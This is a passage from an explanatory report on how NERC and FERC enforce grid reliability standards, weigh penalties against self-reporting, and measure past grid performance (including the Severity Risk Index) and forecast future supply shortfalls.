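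FERC has refused to go much further. In 2017 it rejected NERC's proposals to stop publishing violations from companies' logs and to extend compliance exceptions to some moderate-risk violations. In 2022 it rejected another attempt to reduce the information it receives about minor violations.

NERC said that its case backlog fell by nearly 50% in 2025 and that the two programs for lower-risk violations "are meeting the commission's expectations", according to RTO Insider's *Compliance Exception (CE)* (2026). But closing cases faster does not necessarily make the grid more reliable. In 2014 FERC found it "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" of the find, fix, track and report program to reliability. In 2024 it ordered NERC to develop better measures of its enforcement program, and NERC submitted them in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025).

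### What protection did in aviation and medicine

In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own mistakes would not face prosecution or discipline, with exceptions for accidents and gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

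A change of that size is hard to dismiss, but the comparison was between two periods, with no control group. Denmark removed the penalty for admitting a mistake, but the law also guaranteed confidentiality and made it an offence not to report an incident. The figures can't show whether removing the first penalty mattered more than having one for not reporting.

A controlled study in medicine, *Evaluation of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Voluntary Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Evans and colleagues, 2007), compared ten hospital units in South Australia that changed their reporting system with ten that did not. The changes included staff training, easier and anonymous ways to report, and more feedback. In inpatient units, they produced about 60 additional reports per 10,000 occupied bed-days, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 97. The researchers did not assign units at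 random, and because the units made all the changes together, anonymity may account for only part of the increase.

More reports don't always mean better safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their mortality. Reports can help only if somebody acts on them, and mortality may be too crude a measure to detect any benefit.

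Any of this is difficult to apply to the grid because a Danish air traffic controller decides alone whether to report, whereas a utility's report may pass through engineers, managers and lawyers. An engineer might still hesitate if only the company is protected, as might a lawyer if only the engineer is.

### The case for penalties

FirstEnergy let trees grow into its power lines in 2003. A candid report afterwards would have been useful, but trimming the trees would have been much better. Utilities can save money by putting off maintenance, and much of the cost of a resulting blackout falls on other people. A penalty makes neglect more expensive before anything fails. Norman Bay, then FERC's director of enforcement, said the FPL settlement showed the "high priority" FERC gives to reliability (FERC 2009). In 2013, NERC wanted to drop the officer's sworn statement in many cases, but FERC kept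 it so that senior managers would know about violations.

The amount of neglect that penalties prevent is hard to measure. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So removing one kind of legal threat does not necessarily make people careless. But these doctors could still face discipline and saw their patients in person, while a utility that postpones tree trimming may never meet the people it endangers.

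Penalties can also encourage companies to admit violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied a US environmental program that reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, and if the regulator gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the Danish experience, where the law protected people who reported and threatened people who didn't. These findings suggest that less enforcement doesn't always lead to more openness, although disclosing a violation is different from writing a candid account of an accident.

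The people who lost power had no say in how the utility maintained its equipment, and most of them cannot choose another grid. They have a reasonable claim to know who was responsible and to see some consequence, even if engineers learn nothing from the penalty. Fines satisfy this claim imperfectly. None of FPL's $25 million went directly to its customers. The Imperial Irrigation District is a public body that depends on its customers for revenue, so some of the people who lost power in 2011 probably helped pay its penalty.

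Protection can also shelter companies that repeat the same mistake. NERC originally proposed letting a company that failed to complete a repair under find, fix, track and report receive the same treatment again under a new tracking number. FERC rightly refused, because such a company could have postponed the repair indefinitely by promising it again each time. Any protection for event reports would need a similar limit.

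These are good reasons to keep penalties for neglect and concealment, but weaker reasons to penalise a company for an honest mistake that only its own report revealed. Penalising such a mistake deters little neglect and may make the next report less useful. An overdue relay test is arguably neglect too, so NERC would have to look at whether the company had a reasonable system for catching such mistakes, which takes more judgment than counting the days since the last test.

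### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose a company has found and fixed a violation and is deciding whether to report it. Let *R* be the cost of reporting, *p* the chance that the regulator finds the violation if the company stays silent, and *H* the cost if that happens. Leaving aside honesty and reputation, the company is better off reporting when *R* is less than *p* × *H*.

RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that Georgia Power recently agreed to pay $175,000 for violating NERC's standards. This example uses that amount as the normal fine, and the other figures are invented. Paperwork costs the company $20,000 either way, and reporting the violation halves the fine. The company would then pay $107,500 if it reported and $195,000 if it didn't and was found out, so it expects to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 55%. If the regulator doubled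 the fine when it could prove that the company had known about the violation, being found out would cost $370,000, and the threshold would fall to about 29%.

Actual penalties also depend on the company's conduct. In a notice reproduced by the consultancy Certrec, the Regional Entity SERC gave a company credit for cooperating but increased its penalty because an earlier repair had not prevented the new violation.

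Now suppose the violation is minor enough that a company that reports it isn't fined. If the company pays only for paperwork whether it reports or gets caught, reporting never saves it money. If hiding the violation would bring the normal fine, reporting saves money once the chance of discovery exceeds about 10%. Leniency therefore encourages reporting only if companies lose that leniency by concealing violations.

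When a company writes an event report, by contrast, it may not know whether a detail reveals a violation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does, and the company gets no credit for including it. Including the detail costs 10% of $195,000, or $19,500, on average. If the company leaves it out, the regulator still finds one in five such violations, so the average cost is $3,900. Including the detail therefore costs the company $15,600 more on average than leaving it out.

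Including the detail also has a benefit, because an outsider may notice a fault that the company has missed. Suppose this prevents future outages that would cost the company $10,000 and its neighbours $50,000, again on average. The grid would be better off with the detail in the report, but the company would lose $5,600 by including it.

If NERC promised to treat the disclosure as a self-report, including the detail would cost the company $10,750 on average instead of $19,500. That is $6,850 more than leaving it out, which is less than the $10,000 benefit, so the company would gain by including it. Better detection could have the same effect without any promise. If the regulator found three in five of these violations anyway, leaving the detail out would cost $11,700 on average. Including it would then cost only $7,800 more, even without credit for self-reporting, so the company would again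 include it. But NERC would have to pay for the extra inspections, while the promise would cost it little beyond the reduction in fines.

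## How past grid performance is measured

Event reports explain individual disturbances. To judge whether the whole grid is becoming more reliable, NERC also needs data on thousands of lines, power plants and relays, including those that worked properly. It publishes the results every year in the State of Reliability report, which has a short overview and a long technical assessment. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) compares 2024 with the previous four years, or with years back to 2015 for power plants. It describes industry-wide trends and does not rate individual companies.

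### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures come from three databases, which the owners of the equipment fill in.

| Database | What it records | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission Availability Data System (TADS) | Outages of lines and transformers | Transmission owners |
| Generating Availability Data System (GADS) | Breakdowns and reduced output at power plants | Generator owners |
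| Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS) | Protective equipment that acted wrongly or failed to act | Owners of that equipment |

FERC gained access to these databases in 2016. Reporting to them is generally mandatory. Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis*, for example, describes the generator reports as required under Section 1600 of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which lets NERC demand data from registered entities. Small plants don't have to report, however. The threshold is 20 MW for conventional units, and was 100 MW for solar plants in 2024, the first year they reported.

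NERC also uses some voluntary data. Utilities give figures on customer interruptions to a working group of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, and companies submit event reports through the Event Analysis Process. The event reports show which equipment outages belonged to the same disturbance and why they happened, which the databases do not. NERC also uses the reports to count events by category, and it found one Category 3 event in 2024 that weather had not caused. Texas RE's regional report similarly uses event analyses and the two mandatory notices alongside the databases.

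### How often equipment fails, and for how long

The weighted equivalent forced outage rate measures the share of time that power plants are broken when they are needed. It divides the hours lost to breakdowns by the hours running plus the hours broken down. Suppose a plant runs for 940 hours and is broken down for 60, and a fault limits it to half its output for 80 of its running hours. Those 80 hours count as 40 lost hours, so the plant has lost 100 hours out of 1,000, or 10%. Larger plants count for more in the average. If this plant has a capacity of 900 MW and a 100 MW plant runs for the same number of hours without a fault, their combined rate is about 9%.

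The rate excludes hours when a healthy plant stands idle. If the same plant ran for only 440 hours and had the same faults, the rate would be 20%. A plant that loses business to cheaper competitors can therefore look less reliable without breaking down more often.

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protective systems operated. WECC put it at 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, which it considered favorable. This rate also depends on its denominator, so it can fall even when misoperations rise. For example, 40 misoperations in 800 operations is 5%. A stormier quarter might have 50 in 1,250, which is 4%.

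Transmission outage severity measures line and transformer outages by how much power the lost equipment could carry. A simple count would give equal weight to outages of lines with very different capacities. In the eastern grid, for example, NERC assumes that a typical 400 to 599 kV circuit can carry 2,452 MVA, while a typical 100 to 199 kV circuit can carry 213 MVA.

Frequency response is the extra power that generators, batteries and some customers' equipment provide automatically when frequency falls. Engineers usually express it in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. If the grid loses a 1,500 MW plant and frequency settles 0.06 Hz lower, the response is 2,500 MW per 0.1 Hz. A larger number means the same loss lowers frequency less.

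To measure restoration time, NERC looks at storms that cause at least 20 automatic transmission outages. An algorithm groups outages that happen close together in the same interconnection, and analysts check the groups against weather records. They plot how many lines and transformers were out at each moment. The area under that curve is the number of "element-days" lost, so ten lines out for two days and two lines out for ten days both count as 20.

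NERC reports how long it took to restore 95% of the equipment as well as how long it took to restore all of it. Judged only by full restoration time, Hurricane Milton would appear to have disrupted the grid more than Hurricane Helene in 2024, although Helene was the more disruptive storm. Full restoration after Milton took 71.8 days, the longest for any storm that year, but 95% of the equipment was working after 3.9 days. After Helene, full restoration took 33.4 days, but reaching 95% took 7.6 days. Helene also caused 431 outages and 1,140 lost element-days, compared with 80 outages and 137 lost element-days for Milton.

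### One score for a whole day

The Severity Risk Index (SRI) combines losses of load, transmission and generation into a daily score. The working group that proposed it in 2010 had wanted to score events. According to NERC's *Severity Risk Index Enhancements* (2020), this was impossible because NERC had no way to group operating data by event, so the group scored days as a substitute. The formula is:

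SRI = 1,000 × (0.6 × *R* × *L* + 0.3 × *T* + 0.1 × *G*)

- *L* is the share of demand that customers lost because the supply to their local network failed.
- *R* is a restoration factor. It is 1/4 if the average interruption lasted less than 50 minutes, 1/2 from 50 to under 100 minutes, 3/4 from 100 to under 200, and 1 from 200 minutes up.
- *T* is the share of transmission capacity that went out of service that day, leaving out momentary outages.
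- *G* is the share of conventional generating capacity that broke down that day.

The 2025 edition still refers readers to the 2020 paper, and NERC's undated web page *Bulk Power System SRI Calculation* gives the same weights and restoration factor. As printed, the formula for *L* gives megawatts, which must be divided by peak demand to get a share and a score between 0 and 1,000.

Take an invented day on which 140 million customers have a combined peak demand of 700,000 MW, or 5 kW each on average. A storm cuts supply to 560,000 of them for an average of two hours. NERC would estimate the lost load as 560,000 × 5 kW, or 2,800 MW, which is 0.4% of the peak. The storm also disables 0.5% of transmission capacity and 2% of generating capacity. The three parts of the score are:

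- load: 1,000 × 0.6 × 3/4 × 0.004 = 1.8
- transmission: 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.005 = 1.5
- generation: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0

The day scores 5.3. If utilities had restored power to their customers in 45 minutes on average, the load part would have fallen to 0.6 and the total to 4.1. The factor for restoration time changes in steps, so an average interruption of 99 minutes would give a total of 4.7 and one of 100 minutes would give 5.3.

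A score of 5.3 would be high. The average day in 2024 scored 1.35, and NERC's analysts have generally regarded days below 5 as having a low impact on the bulk power system. The highest score from 2020 to 2024 was 26.09, on February 15, 2021, during Winter Storm Uri.

The two highest-scoring days of 2024 came within a tenth of a point of each other:

| Points from | January 9 | September 27 |
|---|---|---|
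| Lost load | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| Transmission | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Generation | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Total | 4.58 | 4.68 |

On January 9, a winter storm struck the Northwest while tornadoes and thunderstorms hit the East, and half the score came from customers losing power. On September 27, Hurricane Helene caused the largest one-day loss of transmission in five years, but the part of the score from customers losing power was only about a third of what it was on January 9. A utility would prepare differently for these two days, but it couldn't distinguish them from the total score alone.

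The ranking also depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. If NERC gave transmission 60% and load 30%, September 27 would score about 6.7 and January 9 about 4.1. Giving lost load the most weight is reasonable, since customers care whether they have power. But it makes the index less useful as a warning, because operators may lose many lines before any customer notices.

GMLC (2021), a research partnership between the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, made the related criticism that the index ignores how the three losses interact because it simply adds them up. Losing a large power plant and the line that would have brought in replacement power is harder to manage than losing a similar plant and line a thousand miles apart, but the score is the same. GMLC also objected that one score covered three separately operated grids. NERC has since partly addressed this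 second objection, and the 2025 edition has an appendix with scores for each interconnection.

The annual total of the daily scores also has a problem, which is that it mostly measures ordinary power plant breakdowns. Generation has only 10% of the weight, but it contributed 380.2 of the 493.0 points in 2024, or 77%, because some power plants break down every day while customers seldom lose power through a failure of the bulk power system. In 2021, the year of Uri, the total was 536.6, only 9% higher than in 2024. Without Uri's two worst days, it would have been within 1% of the 2024 total.

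### The results for 2025

NERC published the 2026 edition, covering 2025, on June 24, 2026. The weighted forced outage rate of conventional power plants reached 9.2%, "compared to historical norms rarely exceeding 8%", according to the report as quoted by Utility Dive. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants, which use waste heat to generate extra power, were mainly responsible. Unavailable energy rose by 39.8 TWh at coal plants and 19.1 TWh at combined-cycle plants.

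*NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, an opinion article by Montalbano, reports that the rate for coal alone rose from 11.2% to 14.1%. Coal plants that ran less would show a higher rate even with the same number of breakdowns, but the increase in unavailable energy suggests that more equipment was broken.

NERC's explanation is that most large coal units are over 40 years old, and that neither they nor the large combined-cycle units were built to start and stop as often as they now do. It surveyed owners whose units' performance had worsened substantially and received 26 responses. Sixteen units had suffered damage serious enough to prolong an outage, and parts or other supplies were hard to get for eight. NERC concluded that the answers "align with, but do not prove" what the industry says about these plants. The survey could show little more than that, because it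 left out units that start and stop just as often but stayed reliable.

Comanche 3, a 750 MW coal unit in Colorado, broke down in August 2025. An outage from then until the end of the year makes about 2.5 TWh unavailable, so a few large units can noticeably affect the national figure. Montalbano blames Colorado's 2019 climate law for discouraging maintenance at the unit, but she also reports that its frequent outages go back to construction defects and poor maintenance. NERC found that outages for regulatory reasons had increased more consistently than any others since 2017, though it could not link them to a particular policy.

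The American Public Power Association reports that conventional plants performed better during the hardest winter week of 2025, which NERC attributed partly to owners' preparations for cold. NERC had told FERC that forced outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were in line with the past, so the improvement may have been limited to the coldest days. Those days matter most for avoiding blackouts, but a plant that performs well on them can still have a bad year. Batteries, whose capacity grew about as fast as solar, continued to supply rapid frequency response.

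The previous edition also found improvements. Batteries were making frequency steadier in the Texas and western grids, and NERC calculated that the system recovered from Hurricane Helene in half the average time it took after earlier hurricanes of the same strength. Florida's utilities have strengthened their equipment since those earlier storms, but this may explain only part of the faster recovery, because about 50,000 workers from other areas helped repair the damage from Helene and Milton.

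### Telling a trend from a run of bad luck

Some years have worse weather than others. To decide which days were unusual, NERC takes the daily scores for each season in the previous four years and draws a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It applies a similar upper limit to transmission and generation separately, and calls a day above the limit "extreme". If nothing about the grid had changed, about 5% of days would exceed the limit, or 18 days in 2024.

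NERC counted 19 extreme days for transmission, which is what chance would produce, and 26 for generation. If the days were independent, chance would produce 26 or more in roughly one year out of twenty, which is borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance. But the days were not independent, since one winter storm accounted for five of the 26. The generation count is therefore weak evidence that power plants had become less reliable.

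The band identifies unusual days. To test for a trend, the usual approach is to fit a line through several years of data and compare its slope with the standard error, which measures how far the slope could vary by chance. The annual SRI totals from 2020 to 2024 were 477.9, 536.6, 519.3, 471.7 and 493.0. A straight line through them falls by about 3.5 points a year, but the standard error is about 10, so these totals provide no evidence that the grid was getting better or worse. With only five points, a test like this would detect only a steep and steady change.

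NERC also compares the damage from large storms in 2019–2023 with the damage in 2020–2024. The two periods share four years, so any difference in the totals comes from swapping 2019 for 2024. A single hurricane like Helene could account for most of that difference.

### What the measures miss

The SRI counts what failed but does not show how close the grid came to a worse failure. Suppose 2% of generating capacity breaks down on a mild Sunday and again on the coldest evening of the year. The lost generation adds two points to the SRI both times, although operators may have almost nothing left in reserve on the cold evening. An alarm failure like FirstEnergy's in 2003 would add nothing to the SRI if it happened on a quiet day. In March 2026 Robb told Congress that many operational measures showed strong trends even as "close call" events like Winter Storm Fern continued. NERC tracks some near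 misses with other measures, such as its count of energy emergency alerts.

Rare, large failures are hard to see in averages. In 2021 operators cut off customers for 71 hours, nearly all during Winter Storm Uri, and left about 1,000 GWh of demand unserved. Yet the share of hours without such cuts, which NERC also reports, was 99.2% that year. A short record can miss these failures entirely, since one that happens on average once in 50 years has about a 90% chance of not occurring in any given five years. If NERC keeps comparing five years at a time, Uri will drop out of the comparison in the edition that covers 2026.

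The SRI also counts a plant or line outage only on the day it starts. Operators cut power to customers in Texas for nearly three days during Uri, but only two of those days are among the ten days with the highest scores from 2020 to 2024.

NERC has changed what the index counts several times. Its load-loss figures once came from mandatory notices to NERC and the Department of Energy (NERC, 2011) but now come from voluntary IEEE data. Starting with the 2019 edition, the transmission part included lines down to 100 kV instead of 200 kV, along with transformers and direct-current lines, and the generation part included partial breakdowns. These changes made the index more complete, but scores from before 2019 must be recalculated before they can be compared with later ones. The method also affects how storms are counted and ranked. NERC's algorithm split Hurricane Beryl into two events because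 it hit two interconnections, so Hurricane Milton ranked as the second-largest event of 2024 with 80 outages, although Beryl caused 97 in total.

Parts of the formula also haven't been updated as the grid has changed. The generation part covers only conventional plants, so the solar output lost near Odessa in 2022 would have added nothing to it. The formula is even less suited to data centers. In February 2025, a transmission fault led data centers in the eastern grid to drop 1.8 GW of demand. They switched themselves off, so a utility might not record an interruption. If it did, the formula would treat each site as an average customer. At the invented day's average of 5 kW per customer, fifty sites would count as only 0.25 MW. The State of Reliability report describes these incidents, but a reader who followed only the index would miss them. The 2026 edition recommends developing specific,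 measurable indicators for generation performance, so NERC evidently sees gaps too.

Finally, companies supply most of the data about themselves, and they make mistakes. In the 2025 edition, NERC excluded some solar plants from its totals because of data errors and some conventional units because their owners had not finished reporting. The number of conventional units fell from 5,915 to 5,840 in 2024, partly because NERC corrected how it counted combined-cycle plants. NERC also mistakenly attributes the storms of April 1, 2023, to Hurricane Florence, which struck in September 2018.

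Deliberate distortion is probably less of a problem here than in event reports, because a plant's outage hours seldom reveal a violation, NERC publishes only combined figures, and grid operators usually have their own records of when a large plant was running. Misoperation data is more open to doubt because a relay's owner usually decides first whether it acted correctly, and can avoid an investigation by calling a doubtful case correct. If many owners did this, the reported misoperation rate would fall even if the relays worked no better. NERC could check by having outside engineers review a random sample of the operations that owners classed as correct.

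## How future shortfalls are forecast

NERC's summer, winter and ten-year assessments forecast future reliability, unlike the State of Reliability report, which covers past performance. These assessments rely heavily on information from the industry, because utilities know best which plants they intend to build or close.

### From a utility's plans to NERC's risk map

Utilities and grid operators forecast their highest demand and list the power plants they expect to have. NERC collects these projections for 23 assessment areas through the Regional Entities. Industry planners on a NERC subcommittee review the results with NERC's staff, and a senior technical committee then reviews the ten-year assessment before NERC's board accepts it. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) mostly used projections from July 2025. It came out on January 29, 2026, according to Power Magazine's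 *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*, so many of the figures were already six months old.

NERC chooses the risk ratings itself and calls the assessment independent. But the assessment areas supply the demand forecasts and industry planners help review them, so the review could easily miss an error that most planners share.

The demand forecasts assume average weather for the season's peak, so actual demand is equally likely to be higher or lower. NERC's main measure of supply counts operating plants, contracted imports, and new projects that are under construction or have a signed connection agreement. It subtracts plants with confirmed plans to retire. Solar and wind count only for their likely output at the hour of highest demand. For example, NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) counts 30.5 GW of new solar capacity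 as 16.4 GW (a gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 MW).

### Reserve margin, loss of load and unserved energy

The simplest measure of adequate supply is the reserve margin:

Reserve margin = (*C* − *D*) / *D*

Here *C* is the capacity expected at the peak and *D* is the expected peak demand. NERC compares the margin with a target for each area. Planners usually set the target so that a shortage would occur on about one day in ten years. Where an area has no target, NERC applies 15%, or 10% if most of the area's power comes from dams.

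The reserve margin covers only the hour of highest demand. To cover the rest of the year, planners simulate the same year many times with different weather, demand and breakdowns. Suppose they run *n* simulations. If *d*₁ is the number of days with a shortage in the first simulated year, *d*₂ the number in the second, and so on, then:

Loss-of-load expectation = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Counting hours instead of days gives "loss-of-load hours", the version NERC uses for its ratings. Neither version distinguishes a shortage of 1 MW from one of 10,000 MW. Expected unserved energy does. For every hour in which demand exceeds supply, planners record the difference in megawatt-hours. If *u*₁ is the total for the first simulated year, then:

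Expected unserved energy = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

To compare large and small areas, NERC divides this by the area's yearly electricity use and reports the result in parts per million. Twenty parts per million is equivalent to every customer losing about ten and a half minutes of average use a year. The measure is still an average, however. An expected 1,000 MWh a year could mean losing about that much every year or losing 50,000 MWh once in 50 years, and most people would consider the second much worse.

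### Two areas with the same margin

Two hypothetical areas each have 12,000 MW of capacity and a winter peak demand of 10,000 MW, so both have a reserve margin of 20%. In Area A, the plants use several fuels and are well protected against cold. In Area B, many of the plants burn gas from a single pipeline, and its supply fails in severe cold.

Suppose a severe cold spell comes once in five years and pushes demand to 10,000 MW for five hours on each of two evenings. Area A loses 1,000 MW of capacity to the cold and still has 11,000 MW, which is enough. Area B loses 3,000 MW and has only 9,000 MW, so it is short by 1,000 MW for ten hours. If neither area has shortages at any other time, the measures are:

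| Measure | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve margin | 20% | 20% |
| Loss-of-load expectation | 0 | 0.4 days a year |
| Loss-of-load hours | 0 | 2 hours a year |
| Expected unserved energy | 0 | 2,000 MWh a year |

If Area B's demand averages 6,000 MW over the year, its unserved energy comes to about 38 parts per million.

If Area B built another 1,000 MW of gas plants on the same pipeline, its reserve margin would rise to 30%, but the new plants would lose their fuel along with the old ones, and the shortage would be just as large. Protecting half of the vulnerable 3,000 MW would remove the shortage without changing the reserve margin.

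In NERC's projections for 2029, PJM has a summer reserve margin of 18.9%, and SERC-Central, an area centered on Tennessee, has 18.5%. Yet in the simulations PJM has almost ten hours of shortages a year, while SERC-Central has none. Most of PJM's risk is on winter mornings and evenings, when equipment can freeze and fuel can run short, so a margin for a summer afternoon is a poor measure of it.

### The limits for high, elevated and normal risk

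NERC uses somewhat different tests for the ten-year and seasonal ratings. The seasonal tests refer to operating reserves, the spare capacity that operators keep ready in case a plant or line suddenly fails.

| Rating | Ten-year assessment | Seasonal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 2.4 loss-of-load hours a year, more than 20 parts per million of unserved energy, or an official target missed | Reserve margin below target, 2 or more loss-of-load hours in the season, or too few operating reserves on a normal peak day |
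| Elevated | Official targets met, but 0.1 to 2.4 hours, 2 to 20 parts per million, or a possible shortage in a plausible extreme scenario | More than 0.1 hours, or too few operating reserves if demand is extreme or supply unusually low |
| Normal | Official targets met, with less than 0.1 hours and 2 parts per million, and reserves available in plausible extreme scenarios | Less than 0.1 hours, and enough operating reserves in normal and extreme conditions |

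The limit of 2.4 hours a year is much looser than the traditional target of one day in ten years, even though it adds up to 24 hours over ten years, because shortages seldom last all day. MISO's model for summer 2026 gives 0.076 days and 0.235 hours of shortage, or about three hours for each day affected. If every shortage lasted three hours, an area could have shortages on eight days in ten years before it reached the limit. The separate test for official targets would probably catch such an area, because most of those targets still use one day in ten years.

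NERC also uses judgment in setting the ratings. The simulations showed no shortages in SPP, but NERC rates it elevated because seasonal studies found that reserves could run low when wind is weak and many plants break down. WECC-Basin, which covers the Great Basin, has three loss-of-load hours in 2027, which is above the threshold for high risk. NERC rates it only elevated for that year because the western model produces higher figures than a proper average would. The expected unserved energy was only 3 MWh, so the area would be short by about 1 MW on average during those hours.

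### How the seasonal scenarios work

For the seasonal assessments, each area also works out whether it would have enough supply on an unusually bad day. It starts with expected supply and subtracts what is typically lost to breakdowns and maintenance that season. It then subtracts further losses from severe conditions, such as drought, weak wind or fuel shortages, and adds any extra supply operators can call on in an emergency. Finally, it compares the result with normal peak demand and with a "90/10" forecast, a level that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding.

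For summer 2026, New England had expected supply of 28,371 MW and normal peak demand of 24,882 MW, a margin of 14.0%. Typical outages of about 2,500 MW reduced the margin to 4.0%. With extreme demand and further losses, it was −0.9%, a shortfall of just over 200 MW.

Areas choose their own methods for these scenarios, so the results are hard to compare. In its worst scenario MISO had a margin of 3.8%, while the Northwest had 8.8%. Yet NERC rated MISO's risk as normal and the Northwest's as elevated, partly because low snowpack threatened output from the dams that make up more than half of the Northwest's supply. An area that assumes harsher conditions will also show a smaller margin than an equally strong area with a milder scenario.

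### The latest forecasts

For summer 2026, NERC found that every area had enough supply for a normal peak. It rated New England, the Northwest and Saskatchewan at elevated risk, and warned that limited transmission might force operators to cut off customers in far western Texas. Supply across the continent had grown by 58.5 GW in a year, while peak demand had grown by 11 GW. Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting* reports that Texas and MISO, which were rated at elevated risk the previous summer, no longer had that rating.

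The assessment for winter 2026–27, released in November, also found that resources had improved, but that limits on pipelines and transmission could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). New England's pipelines already run full in cold weather to supply homes and businesses, so a gas plant there can lack fuel even when it is in perfect condition.

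The ten-year assessment is gloomier. NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW from 2026 to 2035 and winter peak demand by 245 GW. A year earlier it had expected 132 GW and 149 GW. New data centers account for most of the growth. Thirteen of the 23 areas face difficulties, though the ratings cover only the years to 2030. Eight are elevated at worst, and these five reach high risk:

| Area | High risk from | Reserve margin in 2029 | Target | Loss-of-load hours in 2029 | Unserved energy in 2029 (parts per million) |
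|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | 2028 | 8.6% | 8.5% | 6.61 | 42.39 |
| PJM | 2029 | 18.9% | 23.9% | 9.97 | 65.50 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 2029 | 30.8% | 13.8% | 3.64 | 18.84 |
| WECC-Basin | 2029 | 19.7% | 12.4% | 310 | 2,250 |
| WECC-Northwest | 2029 | 19.1% | 15.8% | 85 | 36.64 |

Only PJM misses its reserve margin target in this table, though MISO's margin also falls below target in winter. Without the simulations, NERC would have seen little wrong in Texas or the two western areas. The western figures come from the model that overstates shortages, so the 310 hours should not be read as a forecast of 13 days without power.

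The 2026 edition, which will use projections from July 2026, does not appear to have come out yet.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Utilities have often overestimated growth in demand. US electricity demand barely rose for more than a decade from about 2008, but utilities kept forecasting growth over the next ten years. NERC says the gap between forecast and actual peaks has narrowed in recent years. But forecasting methods that work well when little is changing can still be inaccurate when data centers suddenly start requesting power.

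In mid-2025, planners expected demand in Texas to peak at 94.7 GW in summer 2026, but the summer assessment published in May 2026 implies a peak of roughly 80 GW. Much of this drop may reflect a change in accounting. Planners first assumed that operators could ask customers, including data centers, to cut 13.3 GW, but later lowered the demand forecast itself to reflect how large computing sites had behaved at peak times. After subtracting the cuts available in each case, the revision is nearer 5 GW, which is still a large change for a forecast less than a year old.

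NERC also compares its supply projections with what happened. In its 2024 edition, it expected 1,104 GW of capacity to be available at the peak in 2025, but the actual figure was 1,070 GW. Solar accounted for most of the shortfall, with 75 GW available instead of the expected 101 GW. Batteries, including hybrid plants, exceeded the projected 23 GW, with 32 GW available.

Most of the missing solar capacity came from a change in how planners count solar, although NERC says the figures support reports of construction delays and cancelled projects. The total rated capacity of solar plants was 189 GW, only slightly below the expected 194 GW. But planners had expected the plants to deliver about 52% of their rating at the peak, and the later figures credit them with about 40%. At the earlier credit, solar would have contributed about 98 GW. Texas had recently adopted a stricter counting method.

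### The MISO correction

A dispute over MISO's risk rating also concerned counting methods. NERC's 2024 ten-year assessment originally rated MISO at high risk. MISO's independent market monitor challenged the figures, and in 2025 NERC corrected them and lowered the rating to elevated. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* for the Schahfer coal plant in Indiana cites the 2024 assessment for the elevated rating.

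Such a mistake would be easy to make with NERC's current reports. For summer 2026, the ten-year assessment gives MISO a margin of 11.0% against a target of 8.1%, while the summer assessment gives it 31.1% against a target of 15.0%. New plants can't explain most of this gap. The ten-year figures probably discount each plant for expected breakdowns, while the summer figures count it at closer to its full output.

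Either method is reasonable if the target is calculated the same way, and MISO is above its target under both. But anyone who compared the 11.0% margin with the 15.0% target would wrongly conclude that MISO was short of power.

### Does NERC count too little supply or too much demand?

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), of the consultancy Grid Strategies, argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that the danger may be less severe than NERC suggests. They say NERC leaves out new plants that will probably connect, gives too little credit to imports from neighbouring areas, and relies on demand forecasts that can be too high. In slides published a month earlier, *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply*, Brooks (2026) found that NERC's assumptions about new generation looked lower than those in other forecasts. But she attributed the shrinking reserve margins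 mainly to growth in demand, as NERC does.

The forecast depends heavily on which planned plants are counted. The projects that NERC considers most certain add only about 60 GW over ten years after retirements, while peak demand grows by well over 200 GW. Some less certain projects will surely open, so counting none of them makes a shortage look more likely than it is. Counting all of them would be worse, because developers often withdraw projects.

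In the assessment, NERC concedes part of the argument. Fast-track programs for new generators in MISO, PJM and SPP started too late for NERC to include most of their projects, and it accepts that MISO's program would eliminate that region's projected reserve-margin shortfall if the plants open as planned. NERC also says that lower demand forecasts could shrink the shortages it projects. It defends the data-center figures by saying that planners count only projects whose developers have made commitments, so the forecasts are probably lower than the technology industry's. Texas planners also cut the requested demand of new data centers by almost half, based on experience with existing sites.

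These precautions are sensible but may not be enough. A developer can apply to several utilities for power and build only one data center, and each utility sees only its own application. According to the summer assessment, several areas have lowered their forecasts because large sites were connecting more slowly than expected. On this evidence, the critics are probably right about demand in the next year or two, but it is much less clear that they are right about 2030, since requests for later years were still increasing.

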